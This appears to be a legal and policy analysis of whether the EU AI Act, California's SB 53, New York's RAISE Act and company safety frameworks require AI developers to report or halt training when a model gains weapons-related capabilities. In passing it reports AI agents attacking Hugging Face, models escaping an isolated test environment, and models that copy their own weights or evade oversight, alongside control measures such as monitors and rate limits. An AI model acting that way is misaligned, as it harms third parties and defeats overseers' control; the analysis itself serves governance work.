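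*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The five-day rule in the Code supports the claim that the attack was reportable. Under the Act's own definition, the answer depends on whether the attack seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or led to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, such as data protection. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data.

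Whether the models had been released could matter in future cases. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models was unreleased, which implies that the other was already public. If the released model was also on the EU market, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the Act did not yet apply. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the case would depend on the unresolved question of whether Article 55 applies to developers before they release a model. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies and that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies.

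### Proposals to report the capability itself

The case for a wider duty is that incident reports leave out useful information, and a government would learn that more than 50 people had died even without a report. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. The day-45 result would fall within their candidates for reporting, which include unexpected findings, safety or security failures, and information "indicative of advanced capabilities in high-risk domains like bio and cyber".

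Early notice would give officials time to act. If the example developer had to report within 72 hours of a confirmed result, the state would know by day 48, 99 days before the planned launch. Officials could ask who uses the checkpoint and how the company guards the weights, and they could alert federal biosecurity staff. Under the present rules, the state might first learn of the result from a quarterly summary as late as day 135. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, makes a more limited recommendation, that California ensure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

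#### Executive Order 14110

The United States once had the beginnings of such a duty. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop certain powerful models. The general compute threshold was 10^26 operations, which California and New York later adopted. Companies were to report "on an ongoing basis" about their training activities, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order mentioned tests for help with biological weapons and for finding and exploiting software flaws.

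In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order would have suited the example better than either state law does, because it called for test results whether or not anything had gone wrong and didn't depend on thresholds set by the company. But quarterly reports could have arrived as late as California's summaries. The order also referred to the performance of a "developed" model, so a company might have argued that it didn't cover a half-trained checkpoint.

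The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would require large developers to report a covered incident within 15 days and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.

#### False alarms

A duty to report capabilities could overwhelm an agency with false alarms. Suppose a developer runs automated tests in four risk areas at four points during training, and each of the 16 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the model has crossed a threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If the developer has to report only after a second test with the same error rate confirms the first, the chance falls to about 4%.

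Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a badly designed set of questions would mislead the developer at every checkpoint. Requiring confirmation would also delay the report, from day 20 to day 45 in the example, and a company that wanted to stay silent could put off the second test. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would partly address this, because a company could not ignore strong evidence by declining to confirm it. Another option is a brief provisional notice followed by a full report, which Arnold and Llerena suggest for incidents where rapid reporting would interfere with the response. Provisional notices would be easy to file, but officials would have to resist treating each one as an emergency.

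#### Leaks

A file listing which companies hold models with weapons abilities would be valuable to thieves and foreign governments. The notice could omit the most sensitive material, since an agency can learn that a model has crossed a threshold without seeing the test questions or the model's answers. Both states already exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests.

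California limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, but it has no matching rule for incident reports, which officials may pass to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. If lawmakers added capability findings to the list of critical safety incidents, the findings would have the weaker protection. Wider sharing increases the chance of a leak even with tight controls, but the likely recipients include the federal agencies best able to respond to a biological threat.

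#### The incentive not to test

The state laws already give companies an incentive not to test their models, and a duty to report would add to it. Arnold and Llerena accept this concern and argue that the law should set minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by skipping the test or doing it badly. Without those requirements, a duty to report bad results could leave the government knowing less than it does now.

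They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Companies would then risk less by being candid, and officials could still see how fast capabilities were advancing across the industry. But such reports would be of little use on day 45, when the state would need to know which company held the model and how well it was guarded. Regular reporting of all test results, as under the executive order, may be better, because filing a report would not imply that something had gone wrong. The Code takes a small step in this direction by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

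Arnold and Llerena point out that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those which stay silent, and this discourages voluntary reporting. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack in July and faced a lawsuit by November. The suit also concerns conduct the company had not disclosed, so it isn't only a response to the disclosure, but a competitor with a similar discovery might still conclude that announcing it invites a lawsuit. Requiring every large developer to report would remove some of the disadvantage of reporting first.

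#### Thresholds and legal authority

A reporting duty tied to each company's own thresholds would fall most heavily on the companies that set them lowest. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the trigger into the statute. The definition of catastrophic risk already refers to "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons, and a rule could require notice when a developer reasonably believes that a model can provide such assistance. People would argue about what counts as expert-level, but they would all be applying the same public standard.

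New York may not need a new statute, because its AI office could arguably adopt such a rule under its existing power to add reporting requirements. California would probably have to amend SB 53, because the law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services narrower rulemaking power over incident reporting. That power lets the office designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's.

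## Duties to hold back, add safeguards or secure the model

Of the three regimes, only the EU's contains a rule that could stop a training run because of what the model can do. The rule is Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which binds only companies that have signed it. Under the measure, signatories "will only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Whether the example developer must stop training on day 45 depends mostly on what makes a risk acceptable.

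### The acceptance test

Each signatory writes its own test. In its framework, it must explain how it will use its capability tiers to judge each risk and justify why a model that passes is acceptable. It must also judge the risks together, because risks that are tolerable separately may be too much in total.

A model that reaches a tier can still pass. The framework describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and the risk may be acceptable if they are in place and work.

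The company must add a safety margin to its judgement. Suppose its biological weapons tier starts at 60 points on a test, and a checkpoint from day 10 scores 51. Later fine-tuning added about 8 points to such scores for the company's past models. This model is also gaining a point a day, and the next test, the automated one in the example, is ten days away. A margin that covered both effects would put the checkpoint at 69, well past the start of the tier, before that test is run. The Code requires an appropriate margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar past assessments have been, but it doesn't prescribe this method or any size of margin.

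Nobody outside the company has to agree with the result. The company must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and may say that they don't. But it must keep records of its key decisions for the AI Office. In its Model Report, it must also justify the decision to proceed in detail and list the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. The Office can therefore challenge a weak judgement, although for a new model it may not see the reasoning until launch.

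Measure 4.2 also applies if a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" fail the acceptability test. The company must then make sure that the risk is and will remain acceptable before it proceeds. The Code does not define "soon".

This could make the duty start on day 20. The automated result is unconfirmed, but the checkpoint has already scored past the threshold, and by the end of the run the model will have been trained with more than four times as much compute. If the developer has no safeguards ready for that tier, it can foresee failing its own test. It could not wait until day 45 to act just because the fuller test was still under way.

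### Whether Measure 4.2 requires a halt to training

The argument for a halt on day 45 has four premises:

1. The developer has signed the Code, which covers development before a model reaches the market.
2. Continuing the training run is "development".
3. The model's systemic risks are unacceptable under the developer's own criteria, or foreseeably soon will be.
4. A signatory may proceed with development only if those risks are acceptable.

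If all four are true, the developer must stop training until it has made the risks acceptable.

A developer could dispute the first premise by citing Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes development work before a model reaches the market. The developer could argue that the Code is a way to show compliance with Article 55, so it can't require more than the Act does. Pistillo cites Measure 4.2 as an example of a duty that applies before public release, but only for models the Act already covers. Apollo Research has summarised his memorandum in two ways. In one, pre-training and post-training fall outside the Act. In the other, they only fail to trigger the Act "per se", which leaves room for duties during development once something else has brought the model within the Act. The second version is easier to reconcile with the Code, which refers to development throughout. A signatory has accepted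 Measure 4.2 as written, whatever the Act requires.

Training very likely counts as development, especially since the European Commission includes the large pre-training run in a model's lifecycle.

The fourth premise is more open to dispute. After the general rule, Measure 4.2 lists what a signatory must do "in particular" when a risk is unacceptable:

- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary
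- add safety or security safeguards
- repeat the risk assessment and the acceptance test

The list does not mention stopping a training run. A company could argue that the drafters would have included such an expensive step if they had meant to require it, especially since they listed four ways of limiting sales. On this narrow reading, the developer can keep training while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

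The wording counts against the narrow reading. "In particular" normally introduces examples, and the signatory must take these steps "prior to proceeding", so the list sets out what it must do before it can resume. Commitment 4, which Measure 4.2 implements, also requires signatories to decide "whether or not to proceed with the development" of the model, which would mean little if development went ahead either way.

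The rule makes most sense as a bar on continuing development once an assessment has found the risks unacceptable, or once the company can foresee that it will. Read literally, the rule would require a company to find a model's risks acceptable before it had a model to test. But the Code requires a full assessment only before market release, unless earlier results make one necessary.

Measure 4.2 covers "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model. Its condition concerns the risks "stemming from the model" and must be met before a company does any of the three. Suspending one activity therefore helps only if it reduces the risk enough for the others to continue. A company might still claim that "and/or" lets it choose which activity to suspend, and that ending the coding work is enough.

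### Day 45 under each reading

If Measure 4.2 bars further development, the example developer would stop the run on day 45 and save a checkpoint. If adding safeguards and repeating the assessment took 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, the run would restart on day 73 and finish on day 115 instead of day 87. Unless the company could use the 100,000 chips for other work, they would sit idle for about 67 million chip-hours, worth about $134 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The staff would also have to stop coding with the model, because the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself.

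The company couldn't avoid this by pointing out that its engineers use an earlier checkpoint than the one it tested. In risk assessment, the Code's term "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few safeguards, and those in wide use.

On the narrow reading, training continues to day 87. The developer still has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, and it can't launch the model in Europe until the risk is acceptable. The model becomes more capable during this work, so the developer may be assessing a checkpoint that is less capable than the newest one.

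A developer can also satisfy the strict rule without a long halt. Suppose on day 45 it ends all staff use of the model, moves every checkpoint to an isolated system and limits access to a dozen vetted engineers. It then finds that nobody can realistically use the model to make a weapon, so the biological risk is acceptable for now. Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed on that basis. The new assessment can reuse the day-45 test. If the isolation and assessment take three days, training stops for that long.

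This use of containment fits the Code's principle of proportionality, which calls for scrutiny to match the risk at each point in the lifecycle. It also fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a model's reach and to harm that spreads along the value chain, because a model that only twelve people can use has little reach.

But containment makes only continued training acceptable. The company would have to judge the risk again before letting thousands of employees use the model for coding or launching it publicly. The safety margin must also allow for containment failing, as it did in July when OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. The case for relying on containment is weakest when training itself is dangerous, for example because a model has tools during reinforcement learning and keeps trying to get out.

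On the best reading, therefore, Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to stop training while the risk is unacceptable but lets it restart as soon as it has contained the risk. In the biology example, that could mean a pause of days. A long halt would be necessary only if the company could not contain the model, or if it had written criteria so strict that containment wasn't enough to meet them.

A company that hasn't signed the code of practice is bound only by Article 55, which requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention stopping. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects mitigation to be continuous, effective and proportionate, with more thorough work "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Continuing a training run after tests confirm a weapons-related capability looks like such a decision. The Commission could argue that nothing short of halting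 was adequate in a particular case, but it would have to derive a duty to halt from the word "mitigate".

### Safeguards that work during training

Under Commitment 5, signatories must add appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving access in stages.

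Only some of these measures would help on day 45. The developer could remove virology papers from the remaining training data, but the checkpoint has already learned from the earlier data. Refusal training usually comes after pre-training. Monitoring and tighter access would work immediately because they apply to the people who use the checkpoint and don't require changing its weights.

The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, given how the company plans to release and distribute the model. A company could reasonably argue that light safeguards are enough for a model with no outside users if the weights are secure. If someone steals the weights, the company can no longer monitor how the model is used, and the thief can fine-tune it to undo its refusals.

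### Securing unreleased weights

A company can't recall a stolen copy of a model, so Commitment 6 of the Code requires adequate cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle, including before release. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. If the example developer cancelled the launch but kept the checkpoint, it would still have to protect the checkpoint for as long as the Code applied to the model.

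A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The Code applies this comparison to each version of a model separately, so the example developer might have to protect the day-45 checkpoint but not the day-3 one. It is unclear whether a checkpoint is exempt if it is weaker than an open model overall but better at biology. Exempting it based on overall ability would leave it unprotected despite its dangerous skill, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's purpose.

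#### Who the company must guard against

Each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these threats as operations on the scale of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one target, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

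The goal must also cover insiders. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, so a signatory has to guard against a model that copies its own weights out of storage or sabotages the company's work.

The Code doesn't expressly require protection against a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more than €1 million. But the goal must cover "other expected threat actors" and account for what the model can do now and what the company expects it to do later. A model that can help design a biological weapon would interest some governments, so the AI Office could argue that the example developer should expect those governments to try to steal it.

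#### What the Code lists

Appendix 4 sets out security objectives and a control for each. For unreleased weights, the company must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and must get an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and transit as appropriate, and limit physical access to data centres. It must authorise each person and program that can reach the weights, and review those authorisations at least every six months.

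The appendix also suggests limiting how fast data can leave an interface that has access to the weights. If the example model's weights take up two terabytes, an intruder limited to one megabyte a second would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit would hardly affect an engineer who reads a few pages of output at a time.

Other controls deal with insiders. They include background checks on staff who could access the weights and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out. A company can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report.

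#### Protection in stages

Signatories may stage these controls "in line with the increase in model capabilities". The example developer could start with ordinary protection and tighten it as the model improves. This saves money and spares early research the delays that strict security causes when engineers need to inspect a model or move it between machines.

Staging becomes dangerous if the company waits for a test result before it prepares the next stage. The model may have gained its weapons ability several days before the day-20 test, in which case every copy made since then has been under the weaker controls. A company can change passwords and cut off access in an afternoon, but it can't vet hundreds of staff or install new hardware that quickly. Because the Security Goal must take expected capabilities into account, a company that foresees reaching a tier during a run should have the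 stronger controls ready before the run begins. On day 20, the developer should at least move to those controls while the fuller test continues. If the alarm proves false, it can relax them.

#### The state frameworks

Both state laws also use the framework to address security before release. New York's law requires a large developer to describe in detail its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. SB 53 requires the same description but does not require it to be detailed.

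Neither law sets a minimum level of security. A company must provide any specific protections it promises, such as hardware encryption and background checks, but a promise of "industry-standard controls" leaves it wide discretion over which controls to use. Theft of the example checkpoint would not by itself prove that the company had broken its framework.

The state provision refers to "internal or external parties", and it is unclear whether a model that copies its own weights counts as a party. The Code explicitly covers this case. A state could rely instead on a separate framework item about models that get around oversight during internal use, but that item also lets the company choose the safeguards.

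### No halt of their own in the state laws

SB 53 and RAISE contain no equivalent of Measure 4.2. A developer's framework must cover how it reviews mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use, but neither law specifies what the developer must decide. A developer that followed its framework, found a severe risk, reported truthfully and released the model anyway would not have broken either law.

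The filing rule in RAISE can bar a company from developing a model in New York, but only until the company has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The rule applies regardless of the model's capabilities.

Both legislatures stated in their findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but neither made that an operative rule. Under the two statutes, a duty to stop on day 45 can come only from the developer's own framework. Older laws still apply, since RAISE makes its duties cumulative with those under other law. California's November suit against OpenAI seeks an injunction under such laws.

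### The rules that California and New York dropped

Both states considered going further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training run. The protocol would have had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown.

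SB 1047 also prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from certain weapons and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Under SB 1047, the developer in the example would have needed a working shutdown procedure on day 0. On day 45, it would have had to assess whether the coding work created an unreasonable risk, and end that work if it did. But the prohibition exempted training, so the run could have continued unless the company's own protocol called for a shutdown. On this point, even SB 1047 was weaker than the strict reading of Measure 4.2.

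The first version of RAISE, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation. Using a model for the staff's everyday coding could therefore have counted as deployment, but it doesn't under the current definition.

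New York may briefly have had this ban in force. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026, counting from Hochul's signature on December 19. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that repealed the ban and moved the effective date to January 2027.

#### Reasons for and against

In his veto message, Governor Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto meant companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

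Newsom's point about size applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also uses a compute threshold. But a badly placed threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company that the law covers unnecessarily only has to produce documents and follow them.

Hochul presented the final RAISE Act as part of a common standard with California. This helps companies that work in both states, which can write one framework and mostly follow one set of definitions. But to match California's law, New York gave up a protection that California had never enacted.

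Critics could also object to the words "unreasonable risk" because a company would have had to predict, from tests that experts interpret differently, how a court might judge a risk that had not yet led to harm. The company might therefore withhold useful models. Supporters could answer that courts already judge whether people have taken reasonable care, and that makers of other dangerous products face similar uncertainty.

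The stronger argument for the dropped rules is that they did not depend on what a company had promised. If a developer's framework said only "we may consider further safeguards", that clause would not stop it from launching the example model under the current laws. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, the developer would have had to hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. Whether this benefit justified the uncertainty depends on how much one trusts companies to bind themselves.

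### Whether the Commission could intervene during training

In the EU, the authorities do not have to rely entirely on the company's judgement. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, in the text of the Act as amended in July 2026, the Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
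- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting the model's availability on the market, or withdrawing or recalling it

A provider that refuses a Commission request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act risks a fine. Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not cover Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate a dangerous model before requesting safeguards for it.

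#### Getting to an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The AI Office can check whether a provider has complied with the Act if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require an earlier request for information, so it would be quicker to use on day 45.

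The Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation. The Commission can then ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company beforehand about its internal tests and safeguards. That would be a good time to ask about the day-45 result, if the Office had a reason to.

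Time is the main practical obstacle. On the earlier timetable, the Office might first see signs of the result in an updated framework on about day 66. If it began an evaluation that day and took 20 business days, the period the Code suggests for companies, it would finish on about day 94, a week after training ended. The Commission could still act before the launch on day 147, but it would be too late to stop the training run.

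#### Whether the powers cover an unreleased model

The Commission's powers apply to "providers", so they also depend on the disputed question of whether the Act binds a developer before release. If the Act applies only from market release, the Commission has no power over the example run. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, as the Commission holds, its powers should too, because it would otherwise have no means of enforcing those duties before release.

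*Recital 97* supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but excludes models that a company uses before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping". The word "sole" could count against the example developer, because its staff use the checkpoint for everyday coding, which may go beyond developing or trying out the model. A company that kept its checkpoint idle between tests would have a better claim to the exclusion.

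The European Commission would have a stronger case if the developer were retraining a model already on the market. In the Commission's view of the lifecycle, a released model that gets another month of reinforcement learning is still on the market. The developer in this example started a new pre-training run, so selling an older model doesn't settle the status of the new one.

#### Whether a halt is a measure the Commission can request

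Even if the powers apply, Article 93 doesn't mention training. The power to restrict a model's availability might support an order to postpone a launch. But "withdraw" and "recall" imply that the model is already available, and a company would argue that "restrict" does too. The Code lists not making a model available separately from restricting its availability, which suggests that the two differ, although the Code can't determine what the Act means.

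The power to request mitigation is more promising. The Act doesn't limit "mitigation measures" to models on sale, and Article 55 refers to risks that stem from development. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could plausibly ask the example developer to secure its weights better or cut off most of its staff's access to the checkpoint. Pausing the run would also mitigate the risk, in that the model would stop gaining ability. But the article that grants this power expressly names the drastic market measures, and a court might expect a power to stop training to be named expressly too. The Commission would also have to show that a halt was necessary, which would be difficult if better containment would be enough.

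The company could also offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue under Article 93. The Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and close the matter. A developer facing a long evaluation might offer to pause training until it had secured the weights, and the Commission could make that pause a legal obligation. This is the clearest way the Act could produce an enforceable halt, but it depends on the company making the offer.

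## What companies have promised voluntarily

Under the state laws, a developer has to stop training only if it has promised to in its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made such promises, but Anthropic has since added a condition to its promise, and OpenAI has left its promise out of the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels and the protections each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later.

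In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout the models' lifecycle, including before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no authority could enforce the commitments. OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework when it reported on its progress before the next summit, in Paris.

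Early frameworks were fairly similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. They typically provided for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached one of the framework's thresholds and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This was weaker than a commitment, but few companies had written anything about telling governments. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development of a model at its "critical" level if the company could not mitigate the risk.

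GovAI counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and says the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, improving the policy where necessary, and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company also dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

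Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a new structure that reflects this concern with rivals. It puts recommendations for the whole industry in their own section, separate from the company's safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and sets out commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

The argument for the condition is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer if a less careful rival keeps going and takes the lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a writer who took "significant responsibility" for the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The writer conceded that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if others did not, and that the company was responsible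 for this.

A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the old text was clearly worded as unconditional. The critic argued that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to pause only if others made equivalent promises, and therefore called the change "massive".

The critic's argument is stronger. A company that reserves the right to amend a promise is still bound by it until it does so. If the example developer's framework under SB 53 contained Anthropic's original pledge and the developer lacked adequate protections on day 45, it would have to pause or publicly withdraw the pledge. Under the conditional version, it could continue training without withdrawing the pledge, as long as it believed a rival was close behind. Outsiders could hardly check whether that belief was correct, because that depends on models that rivals have not released.

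Anthropic issued version 3.2 of the policy on April 29, 2026. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. It also covers unreleased models and describes a review conducted before internal deployment.

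A model may since have crossed a threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The summary is weak evidence of what happened or how the company responded.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The latest known version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

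For a model at High, OpenAI promises suitable security controls during development and safeguards before release. For a model at Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate standards.

This pledge might not stop the example run. If, as before, the day-45 test shows that the checkpoint can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, it matches OpenAI's definition of High, under which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The developer would have to secure the weights but could continue training. To reach Critical, the model would have to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to the right equipment, be able to make a biological threat from start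 to finish without human intervention.

#### Testing and decisions during training

OpenAI promises to test every covered model before deployment. It will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. These tests have no schedule, so a company whose forecast is wrong could miss the moment when a model crosses a threshold.

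The framework requires more once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI will then start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. In the example, that work would begin on day 20.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework provides for publishing results for major deployments, but it has no general rule requiring OpenAI to notify a government when a model reaches High or Critical.

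#### Limits of the promise

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

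The standard for safeguards is also vague, since they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards said little about how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The criticism applies less to the halt clause, which requires a definite action.

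OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it said it was changing the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later it classified a model as Critical under the old definitions, and it appears not to have published a new version by the end of November.

### OpenAI's separate framework for SB 53

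On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI identifies it as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. By contrast, the company describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

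The top cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 3, repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the pledge to halt development. This omission is relevant to the dispute over whether OpenAI had to halt development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

An attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts as a framework under SB 53's broad definition. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. OpenAI would reply that it has published and labelled the framework the law requires, and that citing an appendix on governance doesn't make a halt clause elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework part of it.

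OpenAI has the stronger position, because a company would otherwise struggle to know which of its safety documents could lead to a penalty. The position is less clear for GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the Midas Project's February complaint, because OpenAI released that model before publishing the separate framework.

#### What the legal framework requires during training

The one firm rule on release in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high until further safeguards have reduced them enough. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow this rule because it is part of the company's statutory framework.

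The wording on development is weaker. When the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The sentence doesn't expressly require approval before training continues. It does imply that OpenAI would withhold approval if the risk were unacceptable, and a state could argue that continuing to train the model would then breach the framework. But a court might be reluctant to infer a duty to halt, particularly when the company had written an express one elsewhere.

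Testing during training is largely optional. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. It says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or when there is reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI may have set firmer triggers for testing in the full framework it gives the AI Office under the Code.

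The document's scope is even narrower. Its risk processes apply to covered models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models "in some cases" for risks from getting around oversight. On day 45 the example checkpoint has no outside users, and the danger is that a person might use it to make a weapon. A framework with this scope might not apply to the result.

California could argue that such a limit makes the framework incomplete under the statute, which requires it to cover catastrophic risk from any internal use, including an employee's use of a model to build a weapon. The state would not have to show that the developer broke any promise in the framework.

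Anthropic also keeps its legal document separate from its voluntary one. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company may have good reasons for this, such as wanting to experiment with new practices or use definitions that differ from a statute's. But the separation also reduces its exposure to penalties for breaking its more ambitious promises.

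### GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

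OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

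On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. If automated monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by roughly 20%.

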